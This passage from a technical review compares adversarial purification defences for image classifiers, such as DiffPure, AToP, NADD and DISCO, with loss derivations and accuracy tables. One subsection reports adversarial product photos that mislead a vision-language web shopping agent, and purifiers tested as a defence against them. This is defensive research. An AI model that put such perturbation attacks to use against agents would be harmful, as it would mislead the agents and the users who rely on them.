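The figures from 2025 are the highest in the table, but they come from only 100 images, compared with 1,000 for Jang and colleagues, so their standard error is 4 to 5 points. Only the 10-point lead at radius 1.5 is large compared with that error. On CIFAR-10, Jang and colleagues reached 80.3% at radius 0.25 with a vision transformer. At radius 1.0 they reached 39.9%, while Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 46.6% with a weaker classifier.

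Making the classifier more robust can still lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, Jang and colleagues' full method reached 32.5% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, compared with 28.1% for ordinary fine-tuning on all denoised images, but its clean accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 54.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

The certified perturbations also remain small. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour photograph, changes each value by a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as still steep. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to ease it by choosing the noise level for each image, while keeping the same public diffusion models as denoisers.

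A combined loss remains practical when the denoiser is small enough to train from scratch. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026), which certifies a network's features instead of its labels, trains a U-net of about 10 million parameters on

Loss = 1 − E[cos(φ(r(x + δ)), φ(x))] + λ·E‖x − r(x + δ)‖

where φ gives the features. Unlike Salman and colleagues' hybrid, this loss keeps the pixel term throughout training, so the denoiser cannot drift away from the clean image without a penalty.

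## Adding a classification loss to a generative purifier: AToP and diffusion models

Carlini and colleagues certified classifiers by running a diffusion model once on each noisy copy of an image. Most diffusion purifiers clean the image over many steps and give no certificate, so researchers can measure their robustness only by attacking them. These purifiers learn from clean images alone, without a prediction loss. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) added a classification loss to a related kind of purifier, a pretrained network that fills in missing parts of an image. The purifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack rose from 59.6% to 72.9%, and clean accuracy usually rose as well. A stronger test might lower the robust accuracy considerably, because the best-known diffusion purifier's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 45.8% when other researchers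 re-tested it.

### Adding noise and taking it away again

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced that purifier, DiffPure. It first adds Gaussian noise z to the input x′, up to a chosen level σ:

x_σ = x′ + σz

It then lowers the noise level step by step. Write D(x_s; s) for the network's estimate of the clean image when the current image x_s has noise of level s. In the simplest scheme, which Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) set out in *NADD*, a step from level s to a lower level u is

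x_u = (u/s)·x_s + (1 − u/s)·D(x_s; s)

A step from level 4 to level 3 mixes three quarters of the current image with one quarter of the estimate. The network then makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner image, and the process repeats until almost no noise is left. DiffPure's sampler also adds a little fresh noise during this process.

Like the denoiser that Carlini and colleagues used, the network is trained with a squared-error loss on clean images with added noise. It is therefore not specific to any particular attack, and a defender can put it in front of any classifier.

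The noise level σ determines how much of the attack survives. Suppose an observer knows a clean image and its attacked version, and has to guess which one a noisy copy came from. If the two images are a distance r apart, the best guess is right with probability Φ(r/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On CIFAR-10, an attack at ε = 8/255 can move an image a distance of up to 1.74. The last column applies the same formula to two images of different classes, assumed to be 10 apart.

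| Noise level σ | Telling attacked from clean | Telling one class from the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 59% | 89% |
| 16 | 52% | 62% |

Chance accuracy is 50%. At σ = 0.25, the noise hides almost nothing, so a denoiser could reproduce the attack along with the image. At σ = 16, the noise hides nearly all of the attack but also most of the evidence about the class. The useful noise levels lie in between, and they exist only because attacks are much smaller than the distance between classes.

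Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images grow more alike as noise increases. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, this doesn't guarantee that the cleaned image belongs to the original class. They call a change of class "purification error" and illustrate it with data clustered around 1 and −1, where a noisy point that started in one cluster can end up in the other. On an ImageNet photograph of a panda, a standard diffusion purifier began to lose fine details such as a bamboo stick at σ = 4, and the panda was no longer recognisable at σ = 16. (Photographs have far more pixels than CIFAR-10 images, so these levels are not comparable with those in the table.)

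DiffPure therefore uses a small amount of noise. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* reports that the method is still sensitive to image colours and slow. Nguyen and colleagues found that DiffPure took 4.1 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a fast graphics processor.

### DiffPure under stronger attacks

Nie and colleagues reported 71.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with a WideResNet-70-16. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) measured 51.1%, and *ADBM* (2024) lowered the figure to 45.8%, more than a third below the original result.

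*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) cites even lower accuracies, 16.8% and 5.0% for two versions of DiffPure, against an attacker who also knows every random number the purifier will draw. An operator can prevent this by drawing new random numbers for each input, so these figures probably understate DiffPure's accuracy in use. But they suggest that much of its robustness comes from unpredictable noise rather than from removing the perturbation.

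The choice of attack also changes how purifiers compare with adversarial training. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests with a WideResNet-28-10, DiffPure scored 63.1% under AutoAttack and an adversarially trained network scored 63.4%, but under projected gradient descent DiffPure scored 46.8% and the adversarially trained network 66.0%. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) finds the same pattern and recommends comparing defences by their worst result. By that measure, adversarial training scores about 17 points higher than DiffPure in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

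Lee and Kim also proposed a better purifier, which raises the noise gradually over repeated runs. With eight runs, it scored 55.8% under projected gradient descent but took 47 seconds per ImageNet photograph.

### AToP's transform, purifier and loss

AToP destroys part of the input and then restores it. Lin and colleagues tried three random transforms:

- Masking hides a quarter of the image in small square patches.
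- Noise and masking first adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25, then hides a quarter of the patches.
- Full replacement repeats the second transform four times with masks that don't overlap, and keeps only the filled-in patches, so the purifier regenerates every pixel.

A pretrained generative network then restores the image. The main tests use DeepFill, which learned to fill holes in photographs by training against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish real images from restored ones. Lin and colleagues also used a masked autoencoder pretrained on noisy images.

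They start from the pretrained purifier r and fine-tune it with the classifier F frozen. With T for the random transform and C for the discriminator's score, the loss for DeepFill, averaged over images, is

Loss = C(x′) − C(r(T(x′))) + ‖x′ − r(T(x′))‖₁ + λ·max over δ of L(F(r(T(x′))), y)

where x′ = x + δ. The first three terms are DeepFill's original generative loss, now applied to attacked images. The first does not depend on the purifier. The second rewards output that the discriminator scores as real, the third rewards output close to the purifier's input, and the last is the classification loss, with weight λ = 0.1. Lin and colleagues approximate the maximum with the one-step fast gradient sign method, which makes training much cheaper than AdvAE's ten or forty steps.

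The third term compares the output with the attacked image x′ rather than the clean image x. This term is therefore lower when the purifier reproduces the perturbation, and only the classification loss counteracts this. This seems deliberate, since Lin and colleagues write that the purifier may reconstruct perturbations as long as the classifier still labels the image correctly. AToP is one of the few designs whose loss does not use the clean image as a target. Since x and x′ differ by at most ε per pixel, the output should still resemble the original.

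The generative and classification losses guard against different failures. A weak transform leaves parts of the attack in the image, and the classification loss trains the purifier to neutralise them. When the transform is strong, the purifier has to generate much of the image itself, and the classification loss penalises it for producing a convincing picture of another class.

### Accuracy with and without AToP

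The table compares the pretrained purifier with the fine-tuned one, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attack is 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent at ε = 8/255.

| Data and transform | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, masking | 93.4% | 93.4% | 0.0% | 39.5% |
| CIFAR-10, noise and masking | 84.2% | 90.0% | 68.0% | 84.4% |
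| CIFAR-10, full replacement | 76.0% | 80.0% | 70.3% | 73.4% |
| ImageNette, masking | 92.0% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 47.1% |
| ImageNette, noise and masking | 84.2% | 90.2% | 77.3% | 82.0% |
| ImageNette, full replacement | 71.5% | 80.1% | 66.2% | 72.9% |

Adding the prediction loss raised robust accuracy in every row. Clean accuracy rose by 4 to 9 points in the four rows with added noise, which had erased detail that the classifier needed. With masking alone, which removed little, clean accuracy stayed the same or fell by 2 points. The prediction loss therefore improves clean accuracy mainly by restoring detail that the defence removed.

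Lin and colleagues observe that the fine-tuned purifier adds information to the image that helps the classifier, much as Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser did. They do not measure how far the output is from the clean image. They also did not fine-tune a version with λ = 0, so the ablation does not separate the effect of the classification loss from the effect of training on attacked images. In another test, fine-tuning on clean images gave the best clean accuracy, and fine-tuning on attacked images gave the best robust accuracy.

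These attacks approximated the gradient by treating the purifier as though it returned its input unchanged, which often makes a purifier look stronger than it is. In a test modelled on Lee and Kim's, with an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 and 20 steps, fine-tuning added 5.7 points with noise and masking (63.1% to 68.8%) and 15.4 points with full replacement (26.2% to 41.6%).

The main results use AutoAttack and a WideResNet-28-10. The training attacks had an ℓ∞ limit, so the ℓ2 column measures robustness to a kind of attack not used in training.

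| Purifier | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 44.7% | 45.1% | 38.5% |
| Masked autoencoder with AToP | 59.2% | 65.4% | 40.2% |
| DeepFill | 59.6% | 63.7% | 38.9% |
| DeepFill with AToP | 72.9% | 80.5% | 43.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the gain was larger against the attack not used in training than against the training attack, so the purifier had not merely memorised the latter. On CIFAR-100, the gain was only 2 to 5 points.

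A further comparison, with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, includes a spatial attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | ℓ2, ε = 1 | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on all three | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |
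| AToP | 89.1% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 56.4% |

Adversarial training on one attack gave little protection against the others, while both purifiers resisted all three. AToP's lead over DiffPure was at most 2.5 points, which is about the size of the sampling error with 512 test images. DiffPure has no classification loss, so random corruption followed by generative restoration is apparently enough to resist unfamiliar attacks, at least attacks of this strength.

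Lin and colleagues first tried to fine-tune a diffusion model. Generating 1,000 images and training on them took 144 minutes, compared with 62 seconds for DeepFill, because every image has to pass through many denoising steps before it reaches the classifier.

### Preserving relations between patches: AMRM-Pure

Dou and colleagues later fine-tuned a diffusion model, MaskDiT, in this way. The fine-tuning has no reconstruction term, but at test time their purifier, AMRM-Pure, still changes the image to lower a reconstruction loss.

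Dou and colleagues wanted to preserve an image's meaning, which they measured through attention, the weights a network gives to each visible patch when it fills in a hidden one. On a clean photograph, the network filled in a hole in a roll of tape mainly from a similar hole and the surrounding patches. After an attack, it relied on distant patches that looked quite different. The ideal purifier would restore the clean attention weights, but those are unknown at test time. They lowered the reconstruction loss instead, because in their experiments it rose and fell with the difference from the clean attention weights. When they replaced the attention-based network with a convolutional one, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 6.8%.

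In an ablation, Dou and colleagues tested whether the gain from the classification loss depends on how the purifier works. They also used MaskDiT as DiffPure does, adding noise and then removing it. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 before and after fine-tuning.

| Data | DiffPure's method, before | DiffPure's method, after | AMRM-Pure, before | AMRM-Pure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
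| CIFAR-10 | 43.0% | 47.6% | 50.6% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.6% | 18.6% | 24.4% | 29.9% |
| SVHN | 40.1% | 45.2% | 46.6% | 55.9% |

Fine-tuning raised robust accuracy by about 5 points on every dataset with DiffPure's method, and by 5.5 to 11.6 points with AMRM-Pure. Clean accuracy changed by about a point or less in all six cases. Fine-tuning on ℓ∞ attacks again helped against an unfamiliar attack, raising CIFAR-10 accuracy under an ℓ2 attack at ε = 1 from 64.5% to 73.6%.

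A purifier that lowers the reconstruction loss has an obvious potential weakness. If an attacker finds an image that fools the classifier and already has a low reconstruction loss, the purifier has little reason to change it. Dou and colleagues tested a white-box attack that searches for such images by minimising

(1 − α)·L_rec(x′) − α·L_cls(x′)

where L_rec is the reconstruction loss, L_cls is the classification loss and α sets the balance. At α = 0.9, accuracy was 87.2% without fine-tuning and 88.3% with it, so the attack did little harm. As α rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the attack on the classifier grew stronger, but the reconstruction loss also rose, from 0.04 to 0.19. Dou and colleagues conclude that the attacker's two aims conflict.

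There is only weak evidence that the defence has this advantage. At α = 0.9, the objective is almost entirely the classification loss, yet the standard attack on that loss reduced accuracy to 50.6% without fine-tuning. The small reconstruction term is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 37 points between the two attacks. The combined attack was probably weaker for other reasons, and a better version might find adversarial images that this one missed.

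### Training the classifier on purified images: PurSAMERE

Hoang and colleagues leave the purifier's training alone and adapt the classifier. Their purifier, PurSAMERE, searches near the input for an image that a denoiser can reconstruct well after noise. With D again for the denoiser's estimate, it minimises the expected reconstruction error

R(x) = (1/σ²)·E‖x − D(x + σz; σ)‖²

By Tweedie's formula, D(x + σz; σ) equals x + σz + σ²s, where s is the gradient of the log density of noisy images, taken at x + σz. Substituting this gives R(x) = E‖z + σs‖². For small σ, expanding the square gives

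R(x) ≈ n + σ²·(‖s(x)‖² + 2∇·s(x))

where n is the number of pixel values. The term ‖s(x)‖² is zero wherever the density is level, which could be a peak, a valley or a saddle point. The term ∇·s(x) adds up the second derivatives of the log density, and it is negative at a peak. Minimising R therefore draws the image towards peaks, where typical images lie. To avoid narrow false minima caused by errors in the denoiser, each step uses the gradient at a nearby point where R is higher.

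The classifier h trains on each clean image x and its purified version x_pur in equal parts:

½·L(h(x), y) + ½·L(h(x_pur), y)

The prediction loss thus changes the classifier, as in the certified systems that fine-tune on denoised images. Training needs no adversarial examples. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 8/255 for three limits on the ℓ2 distance the purifier may move the image. Hoang and colleagues call the oblivious attack "gray-box". The white-box attacker knows the purifier and its random numbers.

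| Search radius | Clean | Oblivious | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

Increasing the radius from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points and raised accuracy under the white-box attack by 21 points. An operator who ran only the oblivious test would choose the smallest radius, which is the least robust of the three.

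PurSAMERE's white-box figures may be too high, because the attack approximated the purifier's gradient with the identity, as in AToP's ablation. Hoang and colleagues compare PurSAMERE's 67.9% under a 200-step attack with 42.2% for DiffPure and 47.7% for *ADBM*'s purifier. However, Dou and colleagues obtained those two lower figures using exact gradients. When they approximated the gradient instead, DiffPure scored 78.5%, so PurSAMERE's lead may be due to a weaker attack.

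### More noise without losing the image: NADD

Nguyen and colleagues train nothing new. NADD starts from a public diffusion model, adds far more noise than DiffPure does, and pulls the image back towards the input as it denoises. The target of this pull is the input plus a random vector whose length lies between two limits, so the possible targets form a ring around the input. Each step is a weighted average:

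x_u = (1 − w)·(ordinary denoising step) + w·(target)

The weight w shrinks as the noise falls and drops to zero before the end. The outer limit keeps the result close enough to preserve the class, and the inner limit keeps it from copying the input exactly, since the input may contain an attack.

The early stop was essential because when the pull continued to the last step, the model rebuilt the perturbation and robust accuracy was close to zero. Stopping the pull earlier raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. The ring cannot solve this problem alone, because the clean image may be outside it. The best outer limits were between 0.4 and 1.0, while an attack at ε = 8/255 can move an image 1.74 from the clean one.

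With this correction, raising the initial noise up to σ = 16 improved robust accuracy and barely affected clean accuracy. The next table uses a WideResNet-28-10 with ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and ε = 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | 71.5% | 38.7% |
| Lee and Kim, eight runs | 90.2% | 55.8% | 70.7% | 42.2% |
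| NADD | 90.2% | 59.5% | 76.2% | 44.2% |

NADD scored 12.7 points higher than DiffPure on attacked CIFAR-10 images without losing clean accuracy. This gain is as large as those Dou and colleagues obtained with a classification loss. NADD takes only 1.1 seconds per ImageNet photograph. It still trails the adversarially trained network that scored 66.0% under the same CIFAR-10 attack. The ImageNet figures are less certain because they come from AutoAttack.

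### Screenshots read by a web agent

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested diffusion purifiers as a preprocessing step for an AI agent that reads web pages. The agent, built on the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, had to choose the requested product from five on a shop page. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel, a visible change that left the product recognisable.

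The main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise to the regions that attract the model's attention than to the rest of the page. Like other diffusion purifiers, it normally shrinks its input to 256×256 pixels. On photographs containing text, this shrinking lowered the accuracy of the agent's answers by 35.7 points. Processing the image in overlapping tiles at full resolution reduced the drop to 4.0 points. The table gives results on shop pages at full resolution. The clean cost is the accuracy lost on unattacked pages.

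| Defence | Clean cost, in points | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, no denoising | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, one noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Each robust accuracy was measured on 60 pages, so its margin of error is roughly 7 to 13 points. Even so, knowing the defence clearly helped the attacker. It lowered Divide-and-Conquer's robust accuracy by 30 points and left JPEG compression with almost no protection. Lin, Guo and colleagues treat the figures for aware attackers as upper bounds.

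Adding more noise outside the attention regions raised accuracy by 1.7 points against attackers unaware of the defense and by 23 points against aware ones, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points. As with PurSAMERE's search radius, testing against unaware attackers showed almost none of the benefit. Estimating where to add noise did not help, since Divide-and-Conquer did about as well against unaware attackers without its attention mask. A purifier that estimates the noise level for each image was 18 points less robust than one with a fixed level that reduced clean accuracy by the same amount.

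On clean pages, purifying only the product photos lowered accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page, because the agent bases its choice on those photos. The purifier also did not restore the attacked photos to their original state. For smooth perturbations, a median of 91% of the perturbation's energy remained after Divide-and-Conquer.

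## How much clean accuracy each reconstruction loss keeps: the masked autoencoder comparison

Diffusion purifiers lose clean accuracy because they add noise to every image. A purifier that adds no noise can also lose clean accuracy if it was trained only on attacked images. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, compared six reconstruction losses for purifiers placed in front of the same CIFAR-10 classifier, which has 94.8% clean accuracy on its own. A purifier trained only to restore attacked images lowered this to 89.3%. Training on clean images as well kept it at 94.7% but reduced accuracy under attack by 2.6 points. All the attacks were oblivious, meaning they did not take the purifier into account. In a similar comparison with white-box attacks, accuracy was below 8% with purifiers trained on reconstruction alone.

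### DISCO: restoring attacked images patch by patch

Ho and Vasconcelos (2022) used the simplest of the six losses in *DISCO*. They trained their purifier on pairs of attacked and clean images using only the absolute error ‖r(x′) − x‖₁, which is the attacked reconstruction term of the four-term loss. For CIFAR-10 they made 50,000 pairs by attacking a ResNet-18 with 100 steps of projected gradient descent at ε = 8/255.

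DISCO's encoder computes 64 features for every pixel, and a small network predicts each pixel's clean colour from the features in the 3×3 neighbourhood around it. Ho and Vasconcelos reason that an attack too faint to notice doesn't change an image's overall structure, so a purifier only has to model small patches. Modelling patches takes DISCO 1.6 million parameters, far fewer than a generator of whole images needs. On ImageNet, a single-pixel neighbourhood gave 71.2% clean accuracy and 69.5% under attack, while a 5×5 neighbourhood gave 74.2% and 60.1%.

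With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the reported accuracy is 89.3% on clean inputs and 85.6% under AutoAttack. An ordinary autoencoder in the same position scored 76.5% on clean inputs and 67.4% under AutoAttack.

### Six losses in front of one classifier

Chen and Lu measured 85.3% for DISCO with the same classifier and AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Two of the other losses are based on TRADES, a method that trains robust classifiers by adding a penalty to the usual classification loss for differences between the classifier's outputs on the clean and attacked images. Chen and Lu instead penalized differences between the purifier's output images in one version and between its internal codes in the other. The last two losses use masking, which hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in from the rest.

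In the table, D is a distance, e is the purifier's encoder, λ is a weight, and M(x′) is the attacked image with some patches hidden.

| Loss | Formula | Clean | Attacked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | none | 94.78% | 0% | 47.39% |
| Attacked inputs only (DISCO) | D(r(x′), x) | 89.26% | 85.33% | 87.29% |
| Attacked and clean inputs | D(r(x′), x) + D(r(x), x) | 94.74% | 82.73% | 88.73% |
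| TRADES on pixels | D(r(x), x) + D(r(x), r(x′))/λ | 94.75% | 0.85% | 47.81% |
| TRADES on codes | D(r(x), x) + D(e(x), e(x′))/λ | 94.64% | 38.16% | 66.40% |
| Masked prediction | D(r(M(x′)), x) on hidden patches, then D(r(x′), x) | 92.85% | 61.46% | 77.15% |
| Masked autoencoder purifier | D(r(M(x′)), x) on all patches | 92.30% | 88.73% | 90.52% |

"Masked prediction" means predicting hidden pixels, not classes. None of the six losses contains a prediction loss in the sense used for the guided denoiser or AdvAE.

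Chen and Lu's text ranks the loss on both kinds of input below DISCO's, although their table gives it the higher average. Their ranking holds for accuracy under attack, where DISCO leads by 2.6 points, but on clean images DISCO trails by 5.5. If a share p of inputs is attacked, DISCO gives more correct answers only when 2.60p exceeds 5.48(1 − p), which requires p above 68%. By the same calculation, the masked autoencoder purifier beats the loss on both kinds of input once p passes 29%. For a system that rarely faces attacks, the plain sum of the two reconstruction terms is the best choice in the table.

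The two terms can have different weights. *T-ADD* (2025), a defence for radio direction finding, varies the balance with a parameter α. The reported error on clean inputs kept falling as α rose, while the error on attacked inputs was lowest at α = 0.25.

### Subtracting a perturbation that is not there

A purifier trained only on attacked images has learned that every input contains a perturbation. Chen and Lu turn this into an approximation. Let x′ = x + δ. If the purifier works, it changes x′ by about −δ. Since x and x′ are at most ε apart at every pixel, they assume that the purifier makes nearly the same change to both:

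r(x) − x ≈ r(x′) − x′ ≈ −δ

The classifier's answer on a purified clean image is then

F(r(x)) ≈ F(x − δ)

The right-hand side contains no purifier, so it can be tested with a classifier alone. For this test, δ was computed for CIFAR-10 images with projected gradient descent and subtracted from the clean images. An undefended ResNet-18 reached 89.94% accuracy on the resulting images, compared with 95.16% on unchanged ones. This drop of 5.2 points is close to the 5.5 points that the WideResNet loses with DISCO.

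The first step of the derivation does not follow from x and x′ being close, although the agreement is suggestive. A perfect purifier would subtract δ from x′ and leave x unchanged, however close they are. The network trained on both kinds of input learned much of this distinction, since it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.04 points. The approximation applies to a purifier whose training does not penalise changes to clean images.

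The attacker chose δ to raise the classification loss, so if the loss were nearly linear, subtracting δ would lower it and make the right answer more certain. The measured drop in accuracy must therefore come from the curvature of the loss, which in some cases makes the loss rise on both sides of the clean image.

Results from Ho and Vasconcelos also support the explanation. If a small, misplaced perturbation causes the damage, a classifier trained to resist such perturbations should lose little accuracy. DISCO lowered the clean accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 by 3.9 points, from 76.5% to 72.6%. For three adversarially trained ResNet-50s, the drop was between 0.1 and 1.1 points.

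The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the attack used in training. DISCO kept 92.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 when its training pairs came from the basic iterative method, but only 84.1% when they came from the fast gradient sign method. The fast gradient sign method changes nearly every pixel by the full ε, so a purifier trained on it may have learned to subtract more. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier alone scores 81.7%, Chen and Lu found DISCO more accurate on attacked images (76.9%) than on clean ones (69.8%), as one would expect of a purifier that processes every input as if it had been attacked.

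### Why the TRADES losses left the attack in place

The same approximation helps to explain the failure of TRADES on pixels. Suppose that, early in training, the purifier cannot yet tell clean images from attacked ones and subtracts the same fraction s of the perturbation from both. Let D be the absolute error and d the size of δ. The three losses are then

- attacked inputs only: (1 − s)·d, which is lowest at s = 1
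- attacked and clean inputs: (1 − s)·d + s·d = d, which is the same for every s
- TRADES on pixels: s·d + d/λ, which is lowest at s = 0

DISCO's loss rewards removing the whole perturbation, whatever this does to clean images. The loss on both inputs provides no incentive either way until the network starts to treat clean and attacked images differently, and then it rewards the distinction. TRADES on pixels penalises any correction made equally to both images, because its second term measures only the difference between the two outputs, which an equal shift leaves unchanged. A perfect purifier would minimise this loss too, but if the network starts by copying its input, the loss does little to move it away from copying. In the table, TRADES on pixels reaches 94.75% accuracy on clean images and 0.85% under attack, which is almost what copying would give.

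The version on codes had higher accuracy under attack, at 38.2%, but it has the same loophole as Fortified Networks, where a network can reduce the distance between internal states by shrinking them. Chen and Lu conclude that the idea behind TRADES does not help train a purifier. They report only one result for each version, so a different λ might have changed the outcome.

### What masking and absolute error contribute

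Chen and Lu's own purifier is a masked autoencoder. In training it receives half of an attacked image's 2×2-pixel patches, and at test time it receives the whole image. Its loss has one term for the visible patches, where the network has to remove the perturbation, and one for the hidden patches, where it has to fill in clean content. With absolute error, the two terms add up to ‖x − r(M(x′))‖₁, which is DISCO's loss with half of the input hidden.

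The masked autoencoder's lead over DISCO comes partly from masking and partly from its different architecture. Without masking, that architecture scored 90.5% on clean images and 86.8% under attack. The architecture therefore accounts for 1.2 of the 3.0 points gained over DISCO on clean images, and masking for the other 1.8. Under attack, the architecture accounts for 1.5 of 3.4 points. Results in other settings suggest that this split is fragile. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

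| Patch size | Nothing hidden | 25% hidden | 50% hidden | 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 90.5%, 86.8% | 93.1%, 84.4% | 92.3%, 88.7% | 92.7%, 78.7% |
| 4×4 | 91.0%, 84.9% | 90.8%, 85.1% | 92.1%, 80.2% | 92.8%, 62.6% |
| 8×8 | 90.9%, 64.0% | 91.8%, 60.3% | 92.7%, 55.8% | 91.6%, 67.0% |

Masking raised clean accuracy in eight of the nine settings that used it and lowered accuracy under attack in six. Chen and Lu chose the setting with the highest accuracy under attack of all twelve, so part of its advantage may be luck.

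The choice of distance mattered more than masking. When Chen and Lu trained the same purifier with squared instead of absolute error, clean accuracy rose from 92.3% to 93.6%, but accuracy under attack fell from 88.7% to 69.7%. They explain that squared error gives more weight to large errors, whereas adversarial perturbations are small. For example, a pixel error of 0.1, such as a lost bit of texture, is about three times as large as a perturbation of 8/255. Absolute error therefore penalises it about three times as much, and squared error about ten times as much. Under squared error, a network with limited capacity will use more of it to preserve texture and less to remove the perturbation. *T-ADD* also found absolute error better, with a reconstruction loss of 0.096 on attacked inputs against 0.142 for squared error, although the comparison is fair only if both figures use the same distance.

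### Measuring fidelity with PSNR and SSIM

Two scores are in common use for comparing a purified image z with a reference image x. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, restates the mean squared error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

so 10 decibels more means a tenth of the squared error. The structural similarity index (SSIM), one of the terms in UNICAD's loss, combines the means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_xz of small windows of the two images:

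SSIM = (2μ_x μ_z + c₁)(2σ_xz + c₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_z² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_z² + c₂))

The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fraction stable when a window is dark or flat. The final score is an average over windows. Blurring lowers SSIM even where the average brightness stays the same, because it reduces the variance and covariance.

Chen and Lu give both scores for ImageNet photographs. All the purifiers except theirs use diffusion models.

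| Purifier | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder purifier | 34.80 | 0.93 |
| DDA | 25.51 | 0.75 |
| DiffPure | 25.50 | 0.73 |
| MimicDiffusion | 22.06 | 0.68 |
| ScoreOpt-O | 22.01 | 0.52 |
| ScoreOpt-N | 15.99 | 0.31 |

The masked autoencoder's PSNR of 34.80 corresponds to a typical pixel error of 4.6/255. DiffPure's PSNR of 25.50 corresponds to 13.5/255, nearly three times as much. In the paper's example photograph, DiffPure visibly altered the texture of a kiwi, a strawberry and a piece of bread, while the masked autoencoder only smoothed them slightly.

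High fidelity does not imply robustness, however, because a purifier that copied its input would score perfectly on clean images and stop no attack. For attacked images, some of Chen and Lu's CIFAR-10 scores do not measure recovery fidelity, since they compare the purified version with the attacked image instead of the clean original. Copying the attack would improve these scores.

In some comparisons, the purifier that reconstructs images less faithfully is more robust. On clean CIFAR-10 images, ScoreOpt-O had a lower PSNR than ScoreOpt-N (22.8 against 28.6), but it was more accurate under AutoAttack (89.0% against 81.8%). Chen and Lu suspect that ScoreOpt-O would lose accuracy if its PSNR had to match that of the other methods. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports the same pattern for a different kind of purifier, which had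 the lowest PSNR and SSIM of the methods compared on attacked CIFAR-10 images but the highest robust accuracy.

### Recoloured photographs and a purifier from another dataset

Clean accuracy on an ordinary test set can miss some of the damage a purifier does, because the test images resemble its training images. So Chen and Lu made ColoredImageNet, a version of ImageNet with shifted colours. Classifiers can usually handle such shifts because their training includes randomly recoloured images. Diffusion models are usually trained without them, since a generator trained on oddly coloured pictures would produce more of them. When a diffusion purifier receives a recoloured photograph, it shifts the image part of the way towards the colours in its training data, and the classifier may do worse on the result than on the input. Chen and Lu found that diffusion purifiers were particularly sensitive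 to these colour changes, while purifiers trained like theirs handled them better.

Learning what typical images look like reduces a purifier's clean accuracy. A purifier trained on pairs of images partly avoids this because its training target is always the particular image that the attacker started from, not a typical one.

The second test applied purifiers to a dataset they had not been trained on. The classifier was a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and the attack was AutoAttack at ε = 4/255.

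| Purifier | Training data | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 80.9% | 0% |
| Masked autoencoder purifier | CIFAR-10 | 77.8% | 70.6% |
| Masked autoencoder purifier | ImageNet | 78.0% | 73.9% |
| DISCO | CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 69.1% |
| DISCO | ImageNet | 77.5% | 70.4% |
| DiffPure | ImageNet | 70.0% | 67.1% |
| ScoreOpt | ImageNet | 70.1% | 66.0% |

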